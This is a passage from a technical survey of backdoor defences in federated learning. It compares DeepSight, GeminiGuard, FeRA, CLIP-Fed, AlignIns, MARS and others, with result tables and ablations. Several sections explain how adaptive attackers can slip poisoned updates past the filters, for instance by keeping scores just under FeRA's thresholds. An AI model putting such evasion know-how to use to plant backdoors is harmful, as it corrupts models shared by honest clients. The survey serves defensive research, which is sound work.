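| FLARE | Ten clean images from one class | Server | 3.2 seconds for 10 clients, 28.3 for 50 |
| CrowdGuard | Each client's own data | Sealed programs on the clients | 29.5 seconds for 20 models |
| Zhang and colleagues' detector | 100 clean inputs per class | Server | 2 to 9 seconds for 10 clients, about 20 to 30 for 20 clients on one text task |
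| Active auditing | Artificial inputs and 16 clean examples | Auditing nodes | Little difference between defences on the small image model |

The times come from different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. The amount of computation also grows differently for each method. FLARE compares every pair of clients, so 10 clients require 45 comparisons and 50 clients require 1,225. In CrowdGuard, 20 clients each test 20 models, so the server sends about 400 model copies per round. With 100 clients, it would send about 10,000. The dissimilarity matrices grow with the number of classes. At 100 inputs per class, a task with 100 classes requires about 50 million distances per client.

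FLARE needs the least data, and Wang and colleagues found that seven images were enough. Zhang and colleagues' detector needs more, and its performance improved with larger samples before levelling off. It also uses a limit on normal variation between honest clients. They estimate this limit from early training rounds, so an attack during those rounds could distort the limit the server uses later.

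Access to individual models conflicts with secure aggregation. FLARE and the detector by Zhang and colleagues both require the server to read every client's model. In active auditing, nodes send readable models to their neighbours, some of which may be malicious. CrowdGuard protects the models in a sealed area of the hardware, but the server and clients need suitable processors, and its threat model excludes attacks that extract data from that area.

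Rieger and colleagues designed CrowdGuard mainly for cross-silo systems, where a few organisations have powerful machines. If only some clients have the necessary hardware, the server can have only those clients vote. But the voters may then lack an honest majority, even if most clients are honest.

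## Experiments with defences that combine both signals

If parameter filters and feature detectors make different mistakes, a defence that uses both should stop more backdoors than either alone. A direct test would run the same attack against four versions of a defence, with both signals, with each signal alone and with neither. Three recent mixed defences, GeminiGuard, FeRA and CLIP-Fed, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to a few per cent in most of their tests, but none of those tests compares all four versions.

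### DeepSight, an early mix

The server in Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSight*, combines measurements of weights and outputs. It has no probe images, so it feeds the models random inputs. It takes three measurements:

- The cosine between each pair of clients' updates to the output layer's biases, the constants that a model adds to the score of each class.
- An "update energy" for each class. The server adds up the absolute changes in the weights and bias that lead to that class's output, squares the sum and divides it by the total over all classes. Classes that are common in a client's training data tend to get larger shares.
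- An output ratio for each class. The server runs the client's model and the global model on 20,000 random inputs and averages the ratio of their probabilities. Rieger and colleagues expect a backdoor to raise the target label's probability on any input.

DeepSight's bias cosines and energies are parameter-space evidence. Its ratios require running the model, but they use the model's outputs rather than its hidden activations, so DeepSight is only a partial example of a mixed defence.

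The server clusters the clients separately by each measurement. For each clustering, it sets the distance between two clients to 0 if they share a cluster and 1 if they don't. It then averages the three distances and uses the averages to cluster the clients again. The server also labels a client suspicious if its energies are concentrated on unusually few classes. It removes a cluster when at least a third of its members are suspicious, and clips the remaining updates to the median norm.

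Being an outlier is therefore not enough for removal, so an honest client with unusual data can stay. In a word-prediction test on Reddit posts, DeepSight reduced the ASR to 0% and removed only malicious clients. An earlier version of FLAME also reached 0%, but only about 20% of the clients it removed were malicious.

Rieger and colleagues also tested the filter and the clipping separately, on a system that detects attacks on household devices. When the attackers planted one backdoor, the ASR was 0% with the filter alone and 87.5% with clipping alone. When they planted three at once, it was 41.5% with the filter alone, 31.2% with clipping alone, and 0.6% with both. The more varied poisoned data produced updates that got past the filter, but these updates were also longer, so clipping weakened them. This is good evidence for combining filtering with clipping, but it doesn't show that the filter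 needs two kinds of evidence.

Another test addresses that question more directly. It measured the share of malicious clients that the server caught when it clustered by one measurement alone. These are seven of the 20 cases:

| Case | Bias cosines | Output ratios | Update energies | DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather station, half the data poisoned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weather station, attacker keeps output ratios ordinary | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
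| Weather station, low learning rate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Smart plug, 10% of data poisoned | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Camera, 10% of data poisoned | 16.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Camera, half the data poisoned | 100% | 56.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Word prediction | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Running the models to compute output ratios added no detections, because the update energies, which come from the weights, caught every attacker in all 20 cases. Bias cosines and output ratios failed in different cases, and in all 20 at least one of them caught every attacker, as supporters of mixed defences would predict. The output ratios may still have helped to spare honest clients, which this test did not measure. With 100 models of 20 million weights each, they took 5.7 of the 6.0 minutes that the defence needed.

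DeepSight did badly in some later studies. It failed to stop 3DFed in Wan and colleagues' tests, and Obioma and colleagues measured an average ASR of 48.6% against it over six attacks with IID data. However, Obioma and colleagues may have tested something different, because they describe DeepSight as spectral clustering of covariance matrices, which is not the method in the original paper.

### GeminiGuard: filter by weights, then weight by activations

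GeminiGuard, from Lyu and colleagues, uses the two signals one after the other:

1. The server adds each update to the global weights to recover the client's full weights. To this long vector it appends two numbers, the sum of its cosines with the other clients' weights and the sum of its Euclidean distances from them.
2. It groups the vectors with K-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of several cluster centres. A standard score of how compact and well separated the clusters are determines how many to use. The server discards any client that is farther than a set threshold from the nearest centre.
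3. It runs each remaining model on 50 probe samples and records the activations of every hidden layer.
4. It compares each pair of models by MMD, as FLARE does, and computes each client's average distance $d_i$ from the others.
5. It multiplies each update by a trust weight before adding it to the global model.

The trust weight is

$$S_i=\frac{e^{1/(T d_i)}}{\sum_j e^{1/(T d_j)}},$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose three clients have average distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and $T=5$. The exponents are 2, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The suspect's share falls from a third to about a sixth, which reduces its influence but doesn't remove it.

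The strictness of this stage depends on the scale of the distances. If all three were ten times smaller, the suspect's weight would fall to about 0.00002, effectively excluding it. Activation distances can shrink as training settles, so the same temperature could penalise a suspect more heavily in later rounds. An honest client with unusual activations would receive the same penalty.

#### Two questions about the first stage

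Malicious clients that send similar updates could pass the first stage as a group, because the published rule keeps any client close to a cluster centre and doesn't reject a cluster for being small or far from the others. A single outlier could also pass if K-means gives it its own cluster, since its distance from the centre would be zero.

The second stage may not correct this mistake, because it uses average distances. Suppose four of ten clients are malicious and have identical activations, any two honest clients are 0.15 apart, and any honest client is 0.2 from any malicious one. A malicious client's average distance is then 0.133, compared with 0.172 for an honest one. At a temperature of 5, each malicious client would receive 1.4 times an honest client's weight. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and ten are chosen at random per round, at least four of the ten will be malicious in about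 11% of rounds. FLARE avoids this problem by counting neighbours instead of averaging distances.

The cosines in the first stage may also have little effect, because they compare the clients' full weights, which consist mostly of the global model that all clients share. Suppose the global weights have length 50, and two clients' updates have length 1, lie at right angles to the global weights and point in opposite directions. The cosine between the two clients' weights is still 0.9992, while the Euclidean distance between them is 2. Each client's sum of cosines with nine other clients could then vary by less than 0.01. Unless the server rescales the numbers before clustering, the first stage is close to a pure distance filter.

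#### The comparison with nine other defences

Lyu and colleagues simulated 100 clients and selected ten per round. Twenty of the clients were malicious and poisoned half of their data. The backdoor tests covered five attacks, six ways of dividing the data and three datasets: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Sentiment-140, a collection of tweets labelled positive or negative. Across these 90 combinations, the attack success rate with GeminiGuard never exceeded 1.11%, and it was always the lowest among the defences compared or within half a percentage point of the lowest.

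The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 for Neurotoxin, an attack that makes a backdoor last longer by using weights that otherwise change little during training. In the "main class" setting, clients hold mostly one group of labels.

| Defence | Evidence | IID | Dirichlet skew | Main class | Two classes per client | Image noise | Unequal amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Weights | 6.00% | 15.17% | 7.09% | 13.41% | 8.70% | 16.97% |
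| FLAME | Weights | 7.30% | 15.65% | 8.95% | 52.08% | 9.44% | 22.77% |
| FLDetector | Weights | 7.93% | 20.19% | 6.57% | 14.09% | 9.39% | 44.78% |
| FLGuard | Weights | 6.58% | 10.76% | 13.02% | 28.56% | 12.33% | 39.75% |
| FreqFed | Weights | 6.01% | 16.42% | 8.61% | 26.14% | 4.84% | 26.87% |
| MESAS | Weights | 3.11% | 9.11% | 14.48% | 19.11% | 7.80% | 24.70% |
| AGSD | Weights | 0.95% | 12.66% | 4.15% | 12.52% | 6.91% | 15.87% |
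| FLIP | Neither | 0.46% | 21.34% | 8.37% | 25.08% | 5.15% | 14.55% |
| FLARE | Activations | 10.70% | 34.30% | 14.14% | 8.06% | 9.89% | 17.26% |
| GeminiGuard | Both | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.46% | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.46% |

With two classes per client, FLAME let the backdoor reach 52.08%, while FLARE held it to 8.06%. Under Dirichlet skew, FLARE did worse, at 34.30% compared with 15.65% for FLAME. This suggests that defences based on weights and those based on activations fail under different conditions, so a defence that uses both could make up for the weaknesses of each.

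The pattern is less clear for other attacks. With two classes per client, FLARE had a lower ASR than FLAME against all five attacks on CIFAR-10. Under Dirichlet skew, FLARE had the lower ASR against two attacks and FLAME against three, though FLAME's lead on one of those was only 0.2 percentage points. The better signal therefore depends on both the attack and the skew.

GeminiGuard's 0.25% is far below the better of FLAME's and FLARE's results in both settings. This could be because each of its stages catches what the other misses. But GeminiGuard is not just FLAME combined with FLARE. It clusters differently from FLAME and adds no noise, and it differs from FLARE in using every hidden layer instead of one and in how it calculates trust. Any of these differences could account for part of the improvement.

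Some of GeminiGuard's ASRs are also surprisingly low. With two classes per client and no attack, the CIFAR-10 model was 63.2% accurate. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would give the attacker's label to about 4% of images from other classes even without a backdoor. An ASR of 0.25% is well below that. The target label may be one the model rarely chooses by mistake, or the ASR may leave out inputs that a clean model would also get wrong.

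The backdoor comparison doesn't report clean accuracy, so it doesn't show how much accuracy honest clients lose by using GeminiGuard. The only indication comes from attacks meant to ruin the model. Under three of these, GeminiGuard kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 1.6 percentage points of a clean, undefended model.

#### What the ablations vary

Lyu and colleagues ran an ablation on CIFAR-10, changing the details of each stage of the method to measure how much that stage contributes. They tested against IBA, an attack whose triggers are hard to see.

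| Change | Lowest and highest ASR over the six data settings |
|---|---|
| First stage clusters by weights only | 0.70% to 1.62% |
| First stage clusters by cosine only | 0.90% to 3.02% |
| First stage clusters by Euclidean distance only | 1.60% to 4.95% |
| Second stage reads one layer | 1.30% to 2.17% |
| Second stage reads two layers | 0.95% to 1.58% |
| Second stage reads three layers | 0.50% to 0.87% |

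All of these versions keep both stages. Even with the weakest first stage, the ASR stayed below 5%, so the activation stage may provide most of the protection, but no test ran that stage alone. The smaller differences may also be chance, since the complete defence's own ASR for IBA on CIFAR-10 with IID data is 0.98% in the main comparison and 0.10% in a test of different probe data.

That test replaced the probe samples with samples from a related dataset, such as CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10 or film reviews for tweets. The ASR rose by at most about 0.3 percentage points. GeminiGuard apparently doesn't need probe data that closely match the task, at least for these pairs of datasets.

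Lyu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defence and tried to keep both the weights and the hidden activations close to the average for honest clients. GeminiGuard sharply reduced the attack success rate, which was high without it. The experiment didn't run the same attack against each stage alone, so we can't tell whether the second check made evasion harder.

The reported running time on CIFAR-10 with IID data is 0.035 seconds, compared with 0.011 seconds for plain averaging. The 0.035 seconds is about 1% of the time reported for FLARE, even though FLARE does less work per client, so the two groups probably timed different things.

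### FeRA: several signs at once

Most feature detectors look for clients whose activations are far from everyone else's. FeRA, from Obioma and colleagues, also looks for clients whose activations have changed too little. The reasoning is that honest clients with varied data shift the model's features in varied ways, whereas backdoor training concentrates on one association. The researchers found that the five largest components of this variation were on average 68% smaller for malicious clients than for honest ones.

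The server runs each client's model on 64 probe images and subtracts the global model's penultimate activations. The result is a table of changes, $\Delta_i$, with one row per image. FeRA then computes six metrics:

| Metric | Calculation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral score | Largest eigenvalue of the covariance of $\Delta_i$, the variance along its most variable direction | Features |
| Spatial score | Overall size of $\Delta_i$, the square root of its summed squared entries | Features |
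| Combined score | Weighted sum of the spectral score (0.6) and spatial score (0.4), after rescaling | Features |
| Directional score | Cosine between the client's full weights and the global weights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Parameters |
| Mutual similarity | Highest cosine between the client's full weights and any other client's | Parameters |
| Spectral ratio | Spectral score divided by the median spectral score | Features |

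The *consistency filter* ranks the clients selected in a round and flags a client only if its combined score and directional score are both in the lower half and its mutual similarity is in the top 40%. The *norm-inflation filter* flags a client if its spectral ratio exceeds the median by more than six times the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from the median. Despite its name, this filter uses activations, not update norms.

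If either filter flags a client, the server multiplies that client's update by 0.1. Flagged clients therefore still contribute a little, whether they are honest or malicious.

#### What the consistency filter responds to

The directional score compares full weights, so its values are all close to 1, as in GeminiGuard. FeRA ranks them, however, and tiny differences are enough for a ranking. If $\delta_\perp$ is the part of an update at right angles to the global weights $w^t$, then for a small update

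$$\cos(w^t+\delta,\,w^t)\approx 1-\frac{\|\delta_\perp\|^2}{2\,\|w^t\|^2}.$$

If the global weights have length 50, adding a perpendicular update of length 1 gives a cosine of 0.9998 between the original and updated weights, and an update of length 2 gives 0.9992. A low directional score therefore mostly indicates a large update.

In effect, the consistency filter looks for a client whose weights have changed a lot, whose features on clean images have changed little and whose weights are close to another client's. This combination fits the linear example from the theory section, where the attacker put part of the update in a direction that clean inputs don't use. That part makes the update larger but barely changes the features of a clean probe. A detector with only one of the signals could not compare the change in weights with the change in features.

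Combining the signals also keeps the filter from flagging some honest clients. An honest client that barely trained would change its features very little, but its weights would stay close to the global model's, so it would have a high directional score and pass the filter.

#### Results

Obioma and colleagues used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and selected ten clients per round. Against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-10, they report a backdoor accuracy (their term for ASR) of 1.67%, averaged over three levels of Dirichlet skew ($\beta$ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7).

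| Defence | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.68% | 87.88% |
| Multi-Krum | 87.45% | 77.31% |
| FoolsGold | 72.49% | 82.84% |
| DeepSight | 43.68% | 81.57% |
| FLAME | 11.94% | 85.32% |
| FLTrust | 8.75% | 86.42% |
| FeRA | 1.67% | 86.05% |

An ASR of 1.67% is close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. A clean model with 86% accuracy and evenly spread errors would give the target label to about 1.6% of images from other classes.

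In a wider test of eight attacks, the average ASR was 1.70% at $\beta=0.5$. It rose to 7.63% under more severe skew ($\beta=0.1$), mainly because of three attacks with ASRs of 12.8% to 18.7%. FeRA was also less effective on the small networks often used for images of handwritten characters and clothing, where DBA's ASR was 4.3% to 15.3%. Obioma and colleagues attribute this to the networks' simpler features, which leave less variation for the filter to measure.

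#### What the simultaneous conditions let through

The consistency filter flags a client only if it meets all three conditions, so an attacker can pass by avoiding any one of them. The Anticipate attack did this by keeping the variation in its features high. With the consistency filter alone, its ASR was 95.53%, slightly above the 93.74% with no defence. Adding the norm-inflation filter reduced the ASR to 1.84%.

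The two filters can still miss a malicious client. The median spectral ratio is always 1, so if the MAD is 0.2, the norm-inflation filter flags ratios above 2.2. A client with a ratio below 2.2 and a combined score above the median passes both filters, regardless of its weights. The Anticipate attack overshot this range, but a more careful attacker might stay within it.

FeRA flagged many honest clients in a sensitivity test, even though requiring several signs together should protect them, as in the earlier arithmetic for combining two detectors. With the filter requiring similarity in the top 30%, three runs flagged 16%, 26% and 36% of honest clients while catching 94% of malicious ones. If the three conditions were independent, only about 7.5% of honest clients would meet them all ($0.5\times0.5\times0.3$). The conditions are evidently correlated for honest clients, and the defence relies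 on its mild penalty to limit the damage.

The filter ablation removes only the norm-inflation filter and covers only Neurotoxin and Anticipate. Removing that filter raised Neurotoxin's ASR from 1.35% to 1.74%. No test removed the weight cosines or the activation scores from the consistency filter. The formulas make it plausible that comparing weight changes with feature changes helps, but the experiments don't test this directly.

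#### Probe images from the test set

The 64 probe images come from CIFAR-10's test set. They are less than 1% of its 10,000 images, and the server doesn't train on them, so the overlap hardly affects the reported accuracy directly. But the server gets clean images from the same set used to evaluate the defence, and a real server may have nothing so representative.

When Obioma and colleagues used 64 images from CIFAR-100 instead, the ASR for Neurotoxin rose from 1.35% to 3.64%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 84.5%. FeRA still worked, but less well with probe images that didn't match the task. The ASR also depended on the number of images, and was 3.63% with 32 CIFAR-10 images and 0.74% with 512.

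The choice of layer had a much larger effect. The ASR was 1.35% when FeRA read the penultimate layer and 10.63% when it read a middle layer. When it read an early, a middle and the penultimate layer together, the ASR was 92.84%, as high as with no defence. Obioma and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions obscured the signal. In GeminiGuard, however, reading more layers lowered the ASR. Extra feature evidence can therefore help or hurt, depending on how a defence uses it.

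Another experiment tested FeRA against an attacker who kept the norm and direction of the updates ordinary and introduced the backdoor gradually. The ASR was 10.92% on CIFAR-10 and below 0.5% on four other datasets. These figures come without results for an undefended model, so some of the attacks may have been weak. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the ASR was 0.13% for this attack and 15.26% for the ordinary DBA attack.

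FeRA added about 6.4 seconds per round for ten clients, or 23% of the total round time.

### CLIP-Fed: filter the updates, then repair the features

A defence can also use feature-space evidence after merging the updates. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such defence, CLIP-Fed, which first filters clients by their weights. It reduces the weights to a few dimensions, clusters the clients and keeps a main group of at least half of them. The server then averages that group's models and repairs the result.

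For the repair, the server uses CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text and can sort pictures into named classes without further training. The server also needs images, which it produces with generative models, so it requires no client data. The repair has two parts:

- *Feature rectification* retrains the layers that produce the global model's features. It pulls the features of each image toward CLIP's features for the correct class and pushes them away from those of other classes.
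- *Distillation* trains the global model to give output probabilities similar to CLIP's.

A backdoored model places triggered images near the target class in feature space. The repair is meant to restore the normal arrangement of the classes and so break the link between trigger and label. It doesn't have to identify who planted the backdoor, and it needs only the merged model. In principle, a server could therefore run it under secure aggregation, although the filter before it would still need the individual models.

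Gai and colleagues tested CLIP-Fed with 100 clients whose label distributions differed. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10. BadNets uses a fixed patch as its trigger, LayerAttack concentrates on a few important layers, and AFA is a variant of LayerAttack.

| Attack | No defence | FLAME | CLIP-Fed without feature rectification | CLIP-Fed without distillation | Full CLIP-Fed |
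|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.11% | 3.55% | 6.30% | 7.37% | 2.62% |
| DBA | 91.69% | 4.22% | 3.31% | 4.01% | 2.05% |
| LayerAttack | 14.18% | 2.54% | 6.15% | 5.39% | 0.19% |
| AFA | 18.05% | 4.05% | 3.52% | 4.53% | 1.30% |

Adding either part of the repair to the other lowered the ASR. Gai and colleagues also conclude that either part can weaken a backdoor alone, because both partial versions did better than no defence. But both versions kept the clustering filter, which could explain much of the improvement. FLAME, which also clusters clients by their weights, did better than both partial versions against BadNets and LayerAttack.

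A test with more attackers indirectly supports the repair. On a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, Gai and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 20% to 40%. The ASR for BadNets rose from 5.16% to 10.59% with FLAME, but only from 4.54% to 4.93% with CLIP-Fed. Gai and colleagues don't report how many attackers CLIP-Fed's filter missed, but if it missed more when there were more attackers, the repair must have removed most of what got through.

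CLIP-Fed's clean accuracy under BadNets on CIFAR-10 was 81.5%, compared with 78.9% for the undefended model. At least part of this gain probably comes from what CLIP learned about everyday objects in its earlier training, which the other defences don't use. Gai and colleagues did not test specialised data such as tissue samples or network traffic, for which CLIP may be a less useful teacher.

CLIP-Fed may have had another advantage because the server adds noise to its images in the frequency range that pixel-block triggers change most. This noise should help the repair work against pixel patches like the one in BadNets, but not necessarily against triggers made of ordinary image content.

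### How the three designs differ

| Defence | How it uses the two signals | What happens to a suspect | What the ablations never remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeminiGuard | Filters by weights, then sets trust by activations | Exclusion in the first stage, a lower weight in the second | Either whole stage |
| FeRA | Compares weights and activations within one filter, and uses activations alone in the other | A tenth of its normal influence | Either kind of evidence from the consistency filter |
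| CLIP-Fed | Filters by weights, then repairs the merged model's features | Exclusion before merging | The weight filter, or both repairs together |

If a backdoor caused no unusual activations on the probe data, GeminiGuard would still have its weight filter. FeRA would have no independent check on the weights because both of its filters require unusual activations, so a client with ordinary activations would keep its full influence. CLIP-Fed might still weaken the backdoor through retraining, even without detecting it.

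The defences would also differ in how they treat an update that looks ordinary in its weights but not in its activations. GeminiGuard would accept it with a lower aggregation weight. FeRA would flag it only if its activations varied far too much, because the consistency filter also requires unusual weights. CLIP-Fed would include it in the average and rely on the repair.

The published ASRs don't show which design is best, because the same defence can perform very differently across studies. For example, FLTrust's ASR against BadNets on CIFAR-10 was 8.3% in Obioma and colleagues' IID test, 15.1% in Lyu and colleagues' test with two classes per client, and 84.8% in Gai and colleagues' test with label skew. Differences in the data, the attack and the implementation can therefore change the ASR by more than the one or two percentage points that separate the three mixed defences.

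## Experiments with richer parameter evidence and no feature signal

A filter based on norms and cosines can miss a backdoor for two reasons. The parameters may hold no usable evidence, in which case the server has to run the models, or they may hold evidence that the norms and cosines don't capture. The second is always possible in principle, because a client affects a model's activations only through its update. AlignIns, MARS, FedSurrogate and FedMAST test this possibility in practice by computing more from the weights than a norm or a whole-vector cosine, without running a client's model on any input.

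### AlignIns: overall direction and the signs of large changes

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, argue that a cosine captures only the general direction of an update and misses finer differences. AlignIns therefore checks direction at two levels:

1. It computes the cosine between each client's update and the current global weights.
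2. For every weight, it finds the sign that most clients' updates have. It then takes the 30% of weights that a client changed most and computes the share whose sign agrees with the majority.
3. It discards any client that lies more than one standard deviation from the median on either measure, in either direction.
4. It clips the remaining updates to their median norm and averages them.

If an update covers ten weights, the server checks the signs of the three largest changes. If two of them match the majority's sign, the client scores 0.67. The three count equally, so one very large change cannot outweigh the others, as it can with cosine similarity.

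The main tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious. Xu and colleagues ran three attacks on CIFAR-10 under label skew (β = 0.5), each with two amounts of poisoned data. The ASR was 1.1% to 2.7% with AlignIns and 42% to 86% with no defence. A filter that removed all four malicious clients and no others would have left an ASR of 1.8%.

The ablation, which used a BadNets attack, shows where this protection came from.

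| Version | ASR, IID data | ASR, label skew |
|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 2.88% | 94.07% |
| Overall direction only | 3.82% | 77.58% |
| Both | 2.04% | 47.04% |
| Both, then clipping | 2.44% | 1.70% |

Under label skew, the two direction measures worked better together than separately, but the ASR was still 47%. Adding clipping, which uses the plain norm, removed almost all of the rest. No version used clipping alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the direction measures contributed to the final result.

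AlignIns is also sensitive to where its two limits are set. When Xu and colleagues loosened both from one standard deviation to two, the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.7% to 57.5% for BadNets, and from 2.3% to 81.3% for an attack that keeps malicious models close to the global one. The same change made almost no difference on CIFAR-100.

A limit of one standard deviation can exclude many honest clients. If their scores followed a bell curve, each measure would exclude about 32% of them, and the two together would exclude about 53% if they were independent. In their own tests of AlignIns, Subramanian and colleagues measured exclusion rates of 52% to 65% for honest clients, and Abacha and colleagues measured about 41% on CIFAR-10. Malicious clients with extreme scores widen the standard deviation, so fewer honest clients fall outside the limit. This may be why AlignIns excluded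 only 6% to 29% of honest clients on CIFAR-100, where it caught nearly all the attackers.

Other groups' results for AlignIns vary widely. Abacha and colleagues used a similar setting, again with 20 clients, four attackers and β = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, they measured an ASR of 1.0% for DBA, but 87.8% for an attack with a single shared trigger and 93.2% for Neurotoxin. With IID data, all three ASRs were below 0.3%. On Fashion-MNIST, they measured about 95% for every attack, whereas *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) reports 2.7% to 8.4% for BadNets on the same dataset.

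### MARS: a sensitivity score for each neuron

Wan and colleagues start from a definition that involves features. The "backdoor energy" of a neuron is the average change in its output when the trigger $\tau$ appears in the input:

$$E_k=\mathbb{E}_x\,\|F_k(x+\tau)-F_k(x)\| .$$

The server cannot compute this, because it has neither the trigger nor the clients' data. Wan and colleagues therefore use an upper bound. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If $L_k$ is the constant of neuron $k$ in layer $\ell$, and $L^{(j)}$ is the constant of an earlier layer $j$, then

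$$E_k\le L_k\,\Bigl(\prod_{j<\ell}L^{(j)}\Bigr)\,\mathbb{E}_x\|\tau\| .$$

MARS keeps only $L_k$, which it can calculate from the weights. For a neuron that computes a weighted sum with weights (3, 4), the constant is 5, the length of the weight vector. MARS then separates the clients in three steps:

1. It keeps the highest 5% of the scores in each layer and joins them into one list per client.
2. It divides the clients into two groups by the Wasserstein distance between their lists. For lists of equal length, this is the average gap between entries after sorting each list.
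3. It accepts the group with the lower scores, or both groups if they are very close together.

Sorting matters because two malicious clients can store the same backdoor in different neurons. Wan and colleagues compare two malicious lists, (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (5, 5, 3, 2, 2), with an honest one, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The Wasserstein distance between the malicious lists is 0.4, while their distances to the honest list are 2.0 and 2.4. By Euclidean distance, the first malicious list is closer to the honest list (5.5) than to the other malicious one (6.2).

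#### Results and ablations

In the CIFAR-10 sessions where 3DFed defeated the simple filters, MARS caught every malicious client and excluded no honest ones. The ASR was 9.9%, close to this study's clean-model level of about 10%. The result was the same for the oversized attack and CerP, and when Wan and colleagues increased the label skew (β = 0.2). Since MARS doesn't rely on a majority, it also worked when 95% of the clients were malicious, with an ASR of 11.4%.

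The ablations are good evidence that how MARS summarizes the weights matters, because every version had access to the same weights. When MARS used Euclidean instead of Wasserstein distance, CerP's ASR rose from 10.0% to 88.2%, and MARS excluded half of the honest clients. With cosine distance, the ASR was 82.1%. When MARS used all the neuron scores instead of the highest 5%, it caught 77% of the 3DFed attackers instead of all of them.

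MARS added about 4.5 seconds per round to plain averaging, far less than DeepSight did.

#### Between weights and features

MARS uses parameter-space evidence, because it calculates every score from the weights, without probe data. But Wan and colleagues designed the score to estimate a change in features. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) introduced a similar score for repairing centrally trained models and provides some empirical support for this link between weights and features. In those models, the channels (groups of neurons that apply one filter across an image) whose activations the trigger changed most usually had high Lipschitz constants.

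The estimate is rough because a high constant means only that some input could change the neuron's output a lot, and the trigger may not. Wan and colleagues drop the product over earlier layers because it is the same for all neurons in one layer of one model. But MARS compares the models of different clients, whose products can differ. The difference may be small, since all clients start from the same global model.

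MARS would fail in the linear example from the theory section. The Lipschitz constant of a linear score is the length of its weight vector. If the global weights start at zero, the honest and malicious weight vectors both have length 1, so MARS gives both models the same score. MARS works on deep networks because the tested backdoors made some neurons unusually sensitive, but a backdoor does not have to do this.

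Wan and colleagues tested attackers who knew this and kept their models' energies low. MARS still caught every attacker when they constrained the energies weakly. Stronger constraints pushed the attackers' energies below those of honest clients, so MARS accepted every attacker and excluded at least 97% of honest clients. The ASR was 100%, but clean accuracy was 10%, so the model was giving the attacker's label to every image and the server would have noticed.

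A modified version that accepts the larger group reduced the ASR to about 9%, but it can no longer handle a malicious majority. The test also includes only malicious energies that are high enough to detect or below the honest level, and none in between, where malicious and honest energies would be most alike.

### FedSurrogate: finding and replacing the critical layers

Averaging over a whole network can hide a change in a few layers. FedSurrogate, by Abacha and colleagues, looks for those layers afresh in every round:

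1. For each layer, the server computes the average cosine distance between every pair of clients' updates. It selects the five layers where clients disagree most.
2. It clusters the clients by their updates to these five layers, using HDBSCAN as FLAME does, and provisionally trusts the largest group.
3. It computes an alignment score from a fixed set of middle and late layers and averages each client's score over the rounds. It uses these averages to remove some clients from the trusted group and to rescue some from outside it.
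4. For each client it still considers malicious, it replaces the five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client. It then includes the result in the average at 0.3 of the normal weight. Rescued clients get a weight of 0.7.

If the server catches four malicious clients out of 20 and gives the other 16 full weight, the repaired models make up $1.2/17.2$, or about 7%, of the average. Their unselected layers still come from malicious clients, so the method depends on selecting the right layers. Disagreement between clients is an imperfect way to choose them, because honest clients with different labels also disagree, especially in the last layer.

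The paper is unclear about the third step. It describes high alignment scores as typical of honest clients, but its rules remove clients with high scores and rescue those with low ones.

Abacha and colleagues tested FedSurrogate on four image datasets against three attacks: a single-trigger attack, DBA and Neurotoxin. The ASR never exceeded 2.1%. The table gives averages over the three attacks on CIFAR-10 with label skew.

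| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 90.1% | None |
| AlignIns | 60.7% | 87.6% | 41.5% |
| FLShield | 76.0% | 89.9% | 7.1% |
| FLAME | 1.8% | 83.3% | 31.9% |
| FedSurrogate | 1.8% | 87.7% | 7.5% |

FLAME stopped these attacks just as well as FedSurrogate, but FedSurrogate flagged far fewer honest clients and kept accuracy 4.4 percentage points higher. Part of the accuracy difference could come from the noise FLAME adds.

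FedSurrogate also worked against attacks designed for this kind of defence. When an attacker poisoned only the layers that mattered to the backdoor, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 1.1%, but the share of honest clients flagged rose to 16.4%. When attackers knew the defence and made the direction of each layer's update resemble that of an honest update, the ASR was at most 2.5%.

The method depends on an honest majority, and it began to fail before attackers made up half of the clients. The ASR stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, then rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%.

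### FedMAST: many measurements and a record of each client

FedMAST, which Subramanian and colleagues introduced in September 2026, assumes that an attacker who makes one measurement look ordinary will disturb another. The server computes 22 "structural" features of each update, in five families:

| Family | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Size and position | 4 | Norm, distance from the round's average update |
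| Alignment | 4 | Cosine with the average of the other clients, sign agreement with past updates in the last layer |
| Layer energy | 5 | Share of the update's norm in the last layer |
| Shape | 5 | Singular values of the last layer's update, skewness and kurtosis of other layers' updates |
| Cross-layer consistency | 4 | Cosine with the average update in one late layer, spread of changes over the classes |

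The server computes six further "spectral" features from the singular values of the updates to three groups of layers. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along its separate directions. The two features for each group are the largest singular value's share of the sum and the entropy of all the shares, which is higher when the shares are more equal. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a top share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4 and 1.09.

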